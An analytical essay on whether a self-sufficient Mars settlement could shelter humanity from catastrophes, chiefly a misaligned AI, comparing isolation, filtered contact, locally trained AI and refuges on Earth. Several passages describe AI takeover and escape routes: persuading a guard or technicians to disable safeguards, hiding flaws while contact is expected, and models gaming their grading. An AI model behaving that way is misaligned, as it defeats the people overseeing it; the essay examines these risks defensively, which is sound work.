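Matthew Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, his reply to Ord and Thorstad, that an AI sent by radio needs somebody to receive it. He expects some groups to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others to leave specifically to preserve humanity. Many would work hard to prevent contact. He doesn't expect their barriers to be perfect, because some people heard foreign broadcasts even under the harshest dictatorships of the last century. But some settlements might use their own superintelligence to block contact, and only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to survive.

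This argument relies on there being many settlements, some of which are likely to choose isolation. The first town on Mars would be isolated only if its own people adopted and enforced that policy.

Some people already want Mars to be separate from Earth for other reasons. To create a second, independent experiment in civilisation, Haqq-Misra (2014), in *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, proposes that settlers give up their citizenship on Earth and that nobody on Earth be allowed to trade with them, own Martian land or interfere in their politics. *A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars* (2024) builds on this plan and suggests that a separate Martian economy could try systems that would be hard to introduce if it were tied to Earth's. But these rules would not keep out a hostile AI, because they allow the two planets to share research and information for scientific or educational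 purposes, and Haqq-Misra would let settlers accept technology as a gift.

The most direct objection to Rendall's argument came from a commenter called titotal, who said that an AI that wanted to kill the settlers wouldn't need a receiver because it could send an automated probe. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue a settlement that kept to itself. He added that settlers who could detect a probe might have the advantage, since most scholars who compare attack and defence in war think defence is usually easier.

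JordanStone takes the opposite view, that destructive technology will always stay ahead of defensive technology. Nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, even though countries took centuries to build. Neither generalisation settles the question for Mars, because the two sides would be so unequal. Even if each tonne of the settlers' weapons were worth ten tonnes of the attacker's, the settlers would lose to an attacker with a thousand times their tonnage.

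### No contact

Cutting off all communication with Earth would keep out hidden code, false news and offers of help. But the settlers would have to control every receiver, including those on satellites, vehicles and robots. An AI using Earth's largest radio dishes could probably send a signal strong enough for a small homemade receiver to pick up, so one homesick settler might be able to restore contact.

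A settlement that went silent could still be found from records on Earth or by its heat. In Turyshev's example of a settlement with 1,000 residents, reactors would have to produce 95.5 megawatts of heat to supply 19.5 megawatts of electricity. Getting rid of that heat would take about nine hectares of radiating surface, which an infrared telescope could pick out against the cold ground. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, an essay about separating the risks to different populations, considers disguising a refuge spacecraft as an asteroid or sending it away too fast to catch, but concludes that both would probably be expensive and unreliable.

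The settlers would lose medical advice, new designs and help with unfamiliar faults. Turyshev also counts calibration standards, the reference objects technicians use to check their instruments, as outside support if a settlement needs them. Without replacement standards, a pressure gauge could drift for years before anybody noticed.

A settlement meant as a refuge also can't stay isolated forever. The essay on modularity compares humanity to butterflies that live in small groups in separate meadows. Storms and disease wipe out one group after another, but the species survives because a few butterflies occasionally reach an empty meadow and resettle it. If none could cross, every group would eventually die out. A permanently sealed Mars settlement would likewise give up the large gain in survival that comes from resettling an empty planet.

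The settlers would struggle to know when to reopen their links with Earth. They could see through a telescope whether its cities were lit at night, but not whether people or AI were running the power stations. Asking by radio would end their isolation.

Cutting contact with Earth would not fix a flaw in the AI a settlement already has. It may make the flaw more dangerous, because developers on Earth could no longer send a warning or a repair.

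### Filtered contact

The settlers could instead accept only messages simple enough to check. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) examines a similar problem, how to read a message from aliens safely. People can print a short text or a black-and-white picture on paper, and then only its meaning can do harm. A longer or more complicated message usually needs a computer, and it soon becomes hard to separate data from programs. TeX, which many mathematicians use to typeset equations, is a complete programming language. A compressed file may also include the code for unpacking it.

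Running a suspicious program on an isolated computer doesn't remove the danger, because the people studying it have to communicate with it. Hippke and Learned imagine an AI that offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power, and later offers the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that with any fixed chance of escape in each period, the AI will get out eventually. At 1% a year, the chance of an escape within a century is 63%.

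They still recommend reading an alien message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Applied to messages from Earth, that advice would be reasonable for settlers while people controlled Earth but terrible after a misaligned AI had taken over, and the settlers might not know which was the case.

A strict filter might accept only plain text, print it, and limit it to one megabyte a day, enough for about 170,000 words of news, medical advice and repair instructions. At that rate, a one-terabyte AI model would take about 2,700 years to arrive. A short program would still fit, so the settlers would also need a rule against typing any received code into a computer. They would then have to write all their own software fixes, and they would still be open to persuasion and bad advice.

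Cargo needs a filter too, and even accurate inspections can miss dangerous parts. In one of Turyshev's examples, 2% of a batch of parts have a dangerous defect. The test catches 99% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the good parts. Among 1,000 parts that pass, the chance that at least one is dangerous is still 18.6%. To get that below 1%, the test would have to catch more than 99.95% of the defects. These figures are for accidental defects, and an AI that planted a defect would choose one that the test was likely to miss.

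Which exchanges a settlement should restrict depends on the danger. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* suggests that a city designed to survive pandemics should restrict travellers and goods, and could earn income by selling something like software. A city designed to survive a hostile AI could safely import steel or seeds, but should avoid exchanging software above all. A settlement that wanted both kinds of protection could trade very little.

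A filter can only block what arrives after it is in place, so reading Earth's messages on paper would not fix a flawed model the settlers already depend on.

### Older and simpler automation

Simple controls can limit the damage from a flaw already in the settlement's systems. Turyshev recommends command limits that work independently of the AI and safe states that a machine can always return to. For example, a separate circuit could prevent the main computer from closing all the air valves at once. This would protect the settlers whether the command came from an outside attacker, a misaligned local AI or a programming error.

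The circuit protects only the functions it controls. An AI that controlled robots could send one to cut the pipe behind the valve, and an AI that advised the technicians could persuade them to disconnect the circuit during a supposed emergency. To remove the danger of a takeover, the settlers would have to stop using capable AI altogether, or at least keep it away from robots and urgent decisions. They would then need many more workers to run the same industry.

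In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall suggests that some settlements might choose to give up modern technology and survive for a long time, and that a disaster might return some of them to Neolithic conditions. Kai Williams, another commenter, objected that people are unlikely to live on another planet without at least today's level of technology. Williams is clearly right about Neolithic life on Mars, where nobody can breathe the air. Settlers may not need today's level, since the model of 110 settlers has them living without computers, but even they have to make solar cells and spacesuits. Rendall grants that a settlement that had lost modern technology could not defend itself against a probe.

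Simple software also has faults. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how reviewers should judge a reactor's protection against latent design defects in its digital controls. These defects are present from the start but stay hidden until particular conditions trigger them. People have had years to find such defects in old programs, though mostly under conditions on Earth.

### Training an AI on Mars

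A settlement that wanted capable AI without Earth's flaws could train its own, and electricity might not be the main obstacle. Suppose a useful model takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second and uses one kilowatt, including cooling. A thousand chips would finish in about 290 days and use one megawatt, about a twentieth of the electricity in Turyshev's 1,000-person settlement with local manufacturing. A model that needed 100 times as many operations would take nearly 80 years on the same chips, so the settlers could not expect to match the largest developers on Earth.

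Training text would be a greater problem. If 1,000 people each produced 5,000 words a day, they would need about 5,500 years to produce ten trillion words, a plausible amount for training a large model, so the settlers would have to use text from Earth. They could choose books and articles written before modern AI so that the new model wouldn't copy traits from another model's answers, but it would then know less about recent technology.

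The project would also need people. A team of 50 would take a tenth of the settlement's 500 or so workers away from farms, workshops and the clinic, and would still be tiny for the work of building a model, testing it and looking for signs that it was deceiving its developers.

The independence of an AI built on Mars would depend on what its developers still shared with developers on Earth. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes how to search a computer-based safety system for design weaknesses that could make its parts fail together. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, examines which kinds of difference compensate for such failures. Five shared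 ingredients matter for an AI on Mars.

| Shared ingredient | What it could bring to Mars | How hard it would be to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design faults and hidden access for an attacker | Very hard, because it takes a chip industry |
| Code | Programming errors and deliberate back doors | Possible for a skilled team, but slow |
| Training data | Common mistakes and traits from older models | Partly possible, by selecting older text |
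| Training methods | A tendency to produce the same bad goal | Unclear, because nobody knows which changes would help |
| People | The same assumptions and blind spots | Slow, because experts trained on Earth would teach their successors |

Chips are probably not the most important part of an AI for the settlers to replace, though they are the most expensive. A chip carries out a model's calculations but doesn't normally determine its goals. A new model trained by different methods on imported chips would therefore be less likely to share a bad goal with AI on Earth than an imported model running on chips made on Mars. Chips would matter more if a hostile AI had designed them, so the settlers would be wise to stock up on chips made before such an AI could have existed.

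Training methods are the hardest to assess. A fresh start on Mars would probably repeat Earth's failure if nearly every method that produces a capable AI also tends to produce a desire for control, but it could avoid the problem entirely if that desire came from one company's mistake. The settlers would have to commit their workers and chips without knowing which was true.

### Another place to make a misaligned AI

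Building an AI on Mars could also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The settlers would be one more developer, and their AI might be misaligned even if Earth's was safe.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Earth has a 10% chance of building an AI that kills everyone there, and that settlers who rely on a copy of it always die too. If settlers with a safe AI of their own would survive 30% of these disasters, building one would lower the risk of extinction by three percentage points.

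Suppose the settlers' AI has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would certainly kill the settlers and have a 50% chance of destroying Earth's population too. The gain would shrink to 0.6 points. If the chance of misalignment were above 6.25%, building the AI would raise the risk of extinction. The 50% figure may be too high, because an AI that started on Mars would have far less industry than one on Earth. If a misaligned AI had only a 5% chance of destroying Earth's population, the gain would be about 2.6 points.

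The danger depends on what the AI is for. A modest model that diagnosed faulty pumps would probably be unable to attack Earth, but it would also be unable to stop a superintelligence from breaking in. Rendall suggests that isolated settlements might use their own superintelligence as a guard. But an AI able to hold off Earth's could also overpower the settlers, so they would have to make a superintelligence safe, which Earth had failed to do, with fewer people and less time.

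Earth would also have reason to worry. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which discusses people leaving for another star system, points out that they would have no obligation to stay in contact. They might drift apart from those left behind in ideology and technology, which could lead to conflict. JordanStone suggests that aligned superintelligences could monitor every settlement and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. A settlement that had sealed itself off to escape Earth's AI would be the hardest to monitor, and it could not safely let the monitoring AI in.

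### When could a settlement afford isolation?

Settlers would most need protection from Earth while they still depended on it for machines and software. If they cut their links during that period, they would run out of something essential, but waiting until they were self-sufficient would mean installing Earth's software for decades first.

Isolation would also slow the growth that leads to self-sufficiency. Turyshev gives the time a settlement needs to grow from capacity C₀ to C₁, at a yearly growth rate g after replacing what wears out, as:

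time = ln(C₁ ÷ C₀) ÷ g

A settlement growing at 10% a year would take 23 years to grow tenfold. If losing imports and advice through isolation halved its growth rate to 5%, it would take 46 years.

Haqq-Misra discusses the same problem in politics. He acknowledges the objection that colonies backed by governments or companies would be the most likely to succeed, and that Mars should become independent only after several have done so. He replies that by then it would be too late, because Earth's interests would already be established there. Software also becomes harder to replace as more equipment depends on it. But settlers can adopt a new constitution as soon as they agree on one, whereas technical independence also requires spare parts for equipment such as an air plant.

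The National Space Society's *NSS Roadmap to Space Settlement Milestone 31* describes two ways settlements could survive the loss of Earth. A large network of trading settlements might eventually adjust to the loss without having prepared for it. In the nearer term, a settlement could be designed from the start to survive in isolation, using local resources and no trade. The society, an American group that promotes space settlement, lists the lack of an economic reason to build such settlements as one of the main barriers. A company could sell flights to a town that trades, but it is hard to see who would pay for one that doesn't.

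One compromise is to rehearse isolation. The society proposes testing survival settlements by withholding their supplies. Turyshev would lengthen such trials only if the settlers refilled their stocks along the way, because otherwise they might get through a trial just by using what they started with. Rehearsals would reveal missing parts and skills, and could include switching off all communication and every advanced AI. They would be much less useful for finding a misaligned AI, which might behave well as long as it expected contact to resume.

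Another compromise is to keep one town sealed while its neighbours trade with Earth. The trading towns could make parts for the sealed town and pass on only simple goods. But an AI that took over a trading town would be a few hours' drive from the sealed one and would have robots already built to work on Mars.

In *Security Among the Stars*, which focuses on links of this kind, Christopher Lankhof argues that spreading to other planets isn't enough, because a disaster in one place can set off failures in others. Settlements would therefore have to limit these knock-on effects, and Lankhof accepts that doing so makes settlements less economically viable. Lankhof also gives rogue AI as an example of a danger that spreading out would not reduce.

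Even small improvements can matter. Suppose each town in a large network depends on six others, and a town's failure has a 25% chance of bringing down each of its neighbours. The first failure brings down 1.5 towns on average, and each of those brings down another 1.25, so the collapse can run through the whole network. If bigger stocks and spare workshops cut the chance to 10%, the average collapse stops after about two towns.

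Those stocks would help when a neighbour stopped delivering oxygen or spare parts, but not if every town ran the same flawed AI, because every town would already have the flaw. Each town could use a different AI, but Mars would then need several teams to build and check them, and each new AI would add another chance of misalignment.

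## Would a self-sufficient settlement be ready in time?

Nobody knows when a Mars settlement could survive without Earth, but it will probably take decades. Some AI researchers fear an AI catastrophe within a few years. If they are right, the settlement would come too late to protect against AI, the largest danger on Ord's list.

### Where the Mars effort stands

On 8 February 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. In the post, which *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes in full, he said SpaceX could launch to the Moon every ten days and get there in two. Its engineers could therefore test a correction within weeks instead of waiting 26 months for the next launch window to Mars. He still planned to start on a Mars city in about five to seven years.

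The change meant giving up the 2026 window. In March 2025, while still aiming for it, Musk said people might land on Mars in 2029 or, more likely, 2031, as Martin reported in *SpaceX's Starship to leave for Mars end of 2026, Musk says* (2025). By December 2026 he hoped for an uncrewed landing in five to six years, after a Moon landing in late 2028, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

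That estimate leaves little room for delay. The next launch windows open around the start of 2029, early in 2031 and in the spring of 2033. A ship that left early in 2031 would land that autumn, near the start of Musk's range. If SpaceX missed that window, the next ship would not land until late 2033, after the range ends.

In the ten years since 2016, the expected date of the first landing has moved back by about 14 years. Kelvey recalls in *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* that in 2016 Musk proposed landing a smaller SpaceX capsule on Mars by 2018, and that a year later he suggested Starship could land there in 2022. Ryan Westerdahl, the former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years", but this delay is longer than that.

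But SpaceX has made faster progress lately. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after thirteen suborbital tests, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026). Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that on the next flight, in November, the spacecraft released 26 satellites and returned to Texas after about 22 and a half hours. It came down into the mechanical arms of the launch tower, which had never caught a spacecraft before. The booster landed in the sea instead of returning to the tower. SpaceX was aiming to fly again on 16 December at the earliest, 33 days after the November launch, according to Lausson's *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (2026).

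To reach Mars, Starship must also refuel in orbit. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that two giant spacecraft must dock and pump hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen from one to the other. SpaceX had moved a few tonnes of oxygen between tanks on the same ship, but by late August it had not tried a transfer between ships. The next two flights could not have tested it, because each put only one Starship into orbit.

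Wall (2026) points out in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that SpaceX also hasn't shown it can quickly fly the same vehicle again. Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, while the current pace of one every 33 days is about 11 a year. The launch rate would affect how soon a settlement could get its equipment. The 30,000 tonnes that Turyshev allows for 1,000 people would fill 300 ships carrying 100 tonnes each. If each ship needed, say, ten tanker flights, that would mean 3,300 launches, which would take 300 years at the current pace and four months at Musk's target rate, although the ships would still have to wait for a launch window.

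### From a first landing to independence

Musk's figure of 20 years or more is for a city, which could still depend on Earth. In 2017 he thought a self-sustaining city might take 40 to 100 years after the first ships left. If those ships leave in 2031, the city would be ready between 2071 and 2131.

Turyshev concludes that nobody can yet date the completion of an independent population. A credible date has to come from the chains of tasks that lead to it, where each task must wait for the one before:

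earliest date ≥ start date + length of the longest chain

Working faster on a shorter chain of tasks doesn't bring the date forward. If the duration of any task in the longest chain is unknown, the date is unknown too.

Turyshev considers a first human expedition possible within 10 to 20 years, given steady funding and successful tests, but regards that timeline as optimistic. Permanent occupation and local industry would take several more decades. The equipment that has worked on Mars so far is far smaller than a settlement would need. MOXIE, an experiment on the Perseverance rover, made oxygen from the Martian air at a peak rate of 12 grams an hour. A thousand people consume about 35 kilograms of oxygen an hour, roughly 2,900 times as much. Even if they recovered 98% of it, replacing the rest would take nearly 60 times MOXIE's peak output.

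The slowest step may be learning whether people born on Mars can have healthy children there, because somebody first has to be born on Mars, grow up and become a parent. If the first people landed in 2040, the first child was born in 2045 and that child became a parent at 25, the answer would come in 2070. The settlement might work as a refuge before then, but nobody could count on it.

Musk argues that the Moon would provide a foothold sooner than Mars and so protect life from a disaster on Earth. A lunar city might well come first, but it would be a poor refuge from AI. A signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds and a ship in days, so the distance would barely delay a hostile AI on Earth. The settlers would also live in less than half of Mars's gravity. And the city would probably still need supplies from Earth. Gerut reports that even SpaceX's planned lunar factories would import their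 chips, and Turyshev expects broad local industry on the Moon to take several decades.

### How soon could AI become dangerous?

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is before the next launch window to Mars. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and an AI that can do research need not be a superintelligence. But such a system could help build more capable successors, so superintelligence might arrive sooner.

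At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of an AI takeover. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but if one happened by late 2029, there would be no Mars settlement to survive it, since Musk doesn't expect even an uncrewed Starship to land there until about 2031.

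Other researchers expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. If they are right, there may be decades to prepare, but there may also be less of the kind of danger that would make a refuge necessary.

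### What would the delay cost?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and that four-fifths of that risk falls before the settlement is ready. Even a perfect refuge could then remove only 2 percentage points of the risk, because the other 8 come too early. If q were 0.1 once the settlement was ready, the settlement would remove 0.2 points, and the risk of extinction from AI would fall from 10% to 9.8%.

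The share that comes too early depends on both timetables. One simple way to model it is to suppose that half of the total AI risk falls in the first h years, half of what remains in the next h years, and so on. If the settlement is ready after t years, the share it misses is:

1 − 2^(−t/h)

The table below applies this to three possible dates. The first is based on the generous assumption that full independence takes Musk's minimum of 20 years. The other two come from his 2017 range, counted from a first departure in 2031.

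| Half of the AI risk falls within | Missed if ready in 2046 | Missed if ready in 2071 | Missed if ready in 2131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20 years | 50% | 79% | 97% |
| 50 years | 24% | 46% | 77% |

The top row applies to someone who shares Christiano's fears, and in that row even the earliest date is far too late. Someone who expects the danger to build up over half a century could still hope for a useful refuge, but only if the settlers had a reasonable chance of surviving the AI.

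People could not wait for clear signs of danger before starting to build a settlement. Turyshev notes that a few years of warning would not help a project that takes decades, unless most of the settlement's capacity to survive without Earth already existed.

The timing objection is much weaker for risks spread over centuries, such as asteroids. If a danger is equally likely in every year of the next thousand, a settlement finished in 2131 would come too late for only about a tenth of the risk. The same might be true of engineered pandemics, if people can keep making new pathogens indefinitely. It might even be true of AI, if each new generation of developers could make a misaligned superintelligence.

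### Could AI build the settlement faster?

AI brings the danger closer, but it might also help a settlement become self-sufficient sooner. It could design better machines, and robots could run mines and factories on Mars before people arrived. By Turyshev's growth formula, an industry that starts with 1,000 tonnes of equipment and grows by 10% a year takes 34 years to reach 30,000 tonnes. If AI raised the growth rate to 50%, it would take about seven years.

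AI would do less to shorten some other steps. Children would still take as long to grow up, and ships would still take months to arrive. Machines that must last for decades would also need long tests. Turyshev points out that under NASA's standard for 3D-printed parts, engineers must inspect and test the finished product, and that a model's prediction can't replace that evidence.

People who argue that a Mars settlement could be ready in time also can't assume both that dangerous AI is far off and that AI will soon speed up the industries a settlement needs. If organisations are slow to adapt, as Kapoor and his co-authors argue, AI may become dangerous later, but it will also take longer to transform how rockets, reactors and chip factories are built. If AI can transform those industries within a few years, a dangerous AI may be only a few years away too.

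A harder problem is that the builders would have to trust the AI whose failure they want the refuge to survive. If only a superintelligence could finish the settlement in time, someone would have to create one before the refuge was ready. A misaligned superintelligence could keep control of the air systems, computers and robots it built for the settlers, while a well-aligned one would not be a threat they needed protection from. The settlement therefore could not protect them from the AI that built it, though it could still be useful against an asteroid or a hostile AI that another developer made later.

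Relying on a weaker AI could also reduce the refuge's protection by more than finishing sooner increases it. In the earlier example, suppose the AI speeds up the work so that only half of the risk comes before the settlement is ready, instead of four-fifths. If q stays at 0.1, the refuge now removes 0.5 percentage points of risk instead of 0.2. But if the settlers' dependence on the AI lowers q to 0.04, the refuge removes only 0.2 points, the same as the slower settlement. If q falls below 0.04, the slower settlement would have removed more risk.

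The builders could escape the circle if limited automation were enough. In a NASA experiment on Earth called ARMADAS, three robots assembled a metre-scale structure from identical units in about 100 hours of operation. Turyshev calculates that four robots could assemble ten hectares of radiator, slightly more than a settlement of 1,000 people would need, in about 139 days. This assumes 4,000 panels, two hours per panel, robots that work 60% of the time, and deliveries and repairs that keep up. Robots that install thousands of identical panels don't need a general-purpose AI, and specialised machines may do such work more efficiently than humanoids.

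Builders could also have a powerful AI on Earth produce designs, have people check them, and leave the AI behind. This is reasonably safe when checking a design is much easier than producing it. For example, engineers can fill a tank with gas to see whether it leaks. A hidden instruction in a chip or a large control program is much harder to find. Unfortunately, chips and software are also among the things settlers would find hardest to make themselves, so they would most need the AI's help with designs that people couldn't easily check.

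All of this requires enough time between the arrival of AI that can help build a settlement and the arrival of AI that can take over. A gap of five years would include only two or three launch windows. A gap of 30 years would include about 14, which might be enough for limited automation to do much of the building, but people who expect a gap that long have less reason to worry that the settlement wouldn't be ready in time.

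## Are refuges on Earth a better choice, and could settling Mars add new dangers?

For most catastrophes, a good refuge on Earth would probably protect humanity about as well as a settlement on Mars, and people could build it sooner and far more cheaply. A Mars settlement would protect humanity better if Earth became uninhabitable for longer than a refuge could last, or if nobody on Earth could hide from an attacker. One settlement would add little danger, but a solar system with several powerful worlds might be prone to new kinds of war.

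### What would be left of Earth?

After almost any disaster, Earth would still be much easier to live on than Mars. Turyshev notes that people growing food in shelters here would still have Earth's air pressure, gravity and accessible water. Most of the soil would also remain. Survivors of an asteroid impact might face years of darkness and failed harvests, but they could go outside in warm clothes. A crack in a shelter wall would let in cold air but wouldn't kill them, and their children would grow up in normal gravity. They could also salvage spare parts from abandoned cities.

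Engineers who could build a sealed, self-sufficient town for 1,000 people on Mars could also build a copy of it in a desert or under a mountain. They would move its 30,000 tonnes of equipment by ship and lorry instead of on 300 Starships, and experts could visit to fix faults. Mars's only possible advantages over the copy are therefore its distance from Earth and the fact that it is a different planet.

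Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, propose something like this copy as a test. Devon Island in Arctic Canada has a cold, dry plateau where researchers already practise for Mars at a small seasonal station. Turchin and Green argue that if people can't build a self-sustaining base there, they certainly can't build one on Mars.

A refuge on Earth would not protect people from every catastrophe. An asteroid several hundred kilometres across could boil the oceans, though astronomers know of none that size on course for Earth. Turchin and Green think that adequate shelters on Earth could protect people from most of the catastrophes they could survive in a temporary refuge on the Moon or Mars. Their exceptions are a very large impact, massive and irreversible warming, and several lethal pandemics whose germs persist in the environment. People usually plan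 to stay in a shelter only temporarily, but in these cases they might never be able to leave.

Other people could also endanger a refuge on Earth. Those who were hungry, infected or murderous could walk or sail to it, but they could not reach Mars.

Mars would also be the better refuge if an AI used up Earth's surface and ignored Mars. But people in a refuge on Earth could farm with hand tools and would need no software to keep their air breathable, an advantage against AI that a Mars settlement would struggle to match. If the danger were a flaw in AI systems that everyone used, an island without computers might be safer than a Martian town full of robots, though neither would be safe from a superintelligence determined to find every survivor.

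### Would a refuge make any difference?

Many places on Earth could already serve as refuges, although few were built for that purpose. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) describes several. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with about four and a half months of food. One American company sells underground shelters that it says can protect people for six months to five years. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry and would be hard for any epidemic to reach.

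Beckstead argues that building another refuge would help only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that other survivors could not. Many catastrophes would not meet these conditions. A runaway AI is an "overkill" case, because it could probably destroy any survivors. An earthquake is an "underkill" case, because so many people would survive that nobody would need the refuge. Climate change and exploding stars do lasting damage to the environment, which a temporary shelter can't repair.

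That leaves very few cases in which only people in a refuge would survive. Beckstead finds two candidates, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and cobalt bombs, which are nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lived radioactive dust. Half of the radioactive cobalt decays every 5.26 years, so about 7% would remain after 20 years, while most shelters hold only about a year's food. But Beckstead doubts that the dust would spread evenly enough to kill everyone, and there is no public record of anyone building such a bomb.

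Mars faces much the same objection. Settlers there would save humanity from a war on Earth only if the war killed everyone on Earth, or if the survivors on Earth could never recover without the settlers. But a self-sufficient settlement would not depend on Earth's climate recovering, so lasting environmental damage is a weaker objection to Mars than to a bunker.

A food crisis is a more promising case for refuges on Earth. Ash or soot could ruin harvests for years, but the world would still have grain stores, livestock and fish. If those stocks could feed everyone for four months, and kept well enough, they could instead feed one person in 30, or more than 270 million people, for ten years. Beckstead points out that fighting, or pressure to share food equally, might stop people from dividing the food this way. A secret, well-stocked refuge might then keep people alive after everyone else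 ran out of food.

The food itself would be cheap. If each person needed 250 kilograms of dry food a year, 1,000 people would need 5,000 tonnes for 20 years. At $1,000 a tonne, that would cost $5 million, not including storage. Carrying the same food to Mars would fill 50 Starships.

Beckstead still suspects that money would do more good elsewhere than in refuges, for example in conventional work on pandemics and nuclear security, or in testing ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster. Those measures would also help people who could not fit into a refuge.

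Turchin and Green are more hopeful. They reply that even a 1% better chance of survival is worth having, and that the worst disasters are much rarer than slightly milder ones. Suppose that each step up in severity halves the chance of a disaster. Then half of the disasters severe enough to kill everyone outside a refuge would be less than one step above that threshold, so a refuge that could withstand one extra step would save humanity in half of these cases. This is a good reply for volcanoes and asteroids, but it fails for a hostile AI, which could keep attacking until it succeeded rather than stopping at a random level of severity.

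### Bunkers, islands and submarines

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) set a high standard they call surface independence. The people inside a refuge must be able to live in complete isolation from Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. They would also need to be there before the catastrophe, since it might come without warning. A conventional bunker can fail on this point because officials might have only minutes to reach it after a nuclear missile is launched.

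Living underground is difficult even without attackers. People and machines give off heat, which would build up until the refuge became too hot. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat into surrounding rock, ice or flowing groundwater. They also suggest making food by chemical synthesis, which takes less energy than growing crops under lamps but may produce less pleasant meals. Solving these problems for a bunker would also solve part of the problem of living on Mars.

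Remote islands trade some protection for an easier life. One of the best candidates that Turchin and Green consider is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has no airport, and the round trip by ship takes 28 days. About 45 people live at its research station, and the main island has fresh water, harbours and some 3,000 sheep. But it has no large trees for building ships, so survivors who lost theirs could be stranded for good.

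Larger islands would preserve more skills. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology by itself and might repopulate the world within several centuries. It already has an educated population of about five million, which no Mars settlement of 1,000 people could match. Its weakness is that many ships and aircraft could reach it.

A refuge against disease may not need to be remote. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study in which the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia served as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges*, both were highly motivated to keep the virus out. But while the study was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant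 and Western Australia decided to open its borders. Covid also left the rest of the world able to make vaccines, whereas people in a last refuge would have to make their own.

Submarines are better suited to short, violent disasters. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green argue that converted nuclear submarines would be a very cost-effective refuge. They could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years and withstand nearby nuclear explosions. Their crews would eventually need a harbour, so Turchin and Green recommend combining a submarine with a bunker on a remote island.

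| Refuge | How long people might last in isolation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked bunker | Months to about five years | The food runs out, and attackers can reach it |
| Nuclear submarine | Over 90 days now, perhaps years if adapted | It needs a harbour in the end |
| Remote island | Perhaps centuries, with simple technology | Its people live in the open |
| Island with a bunker and submarine | Perhaps centuries | A superintelligence could still reach it |
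| Self-sufficient Mars settlement | Indefinitely, if it works | Nobody can yet build one |

A refuge on Earth could also be ready sooner. If it took five years to build, and half of the total AI risk falls within 20 years, about 16% of that risk would come before the refuge was ready, compared with 79% for a Mars settlement ready in 2071. Being ready early would help little against an AI that can break in, but it would matter a great deal in an engineered pandemic in the 2030s.

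### When would Mars be worth the extra cost?

Turyshev gives a test for choosing between a Mars programme and an alternative, which could be a refuge on Earth or an effort to prevent the catastrophe. Mars is the better choice only if:

Vp(q − e) + (B₁ − B₂) > C₁ − C₂

Here p is the chance of losing Earth's population without either programme, and q is the settlers' chance of surviving that loss. The alternative would prevent a share e of such losses, and V is the value of avoiding one. The Mars programme has other benefits B₁ and cost C₁, and the alternative has other benefits B₂ and cost C₂. In words, Mars has to raise humanity's chance of survival by more than the alternative does, and by enough to justify the extra cost.

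In Turyshev's example, the alternative averts half of the losses, the two programmes have equal side benefits, and Mars costs a thousandth of V more. If q is 0.9, Mars is the better choice only when the chance of losing Earth's population is above 0.25%. If q is 0.6, the threshold rises to 1%, because Mars is then only slightly better than the alternative at averting losses. These numbers illustrate the test and are not estimates of the danger.

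The thresholds depend heavily on V. If the extra cost were $1 trillion, V would be $1,000 trillion in this example, or about eight years of the world's economic output. Someone who cares as much about future generations as Parfit did might set V a hundred times higher, which would lower the thresholds to 0.0025% and 0.01%.

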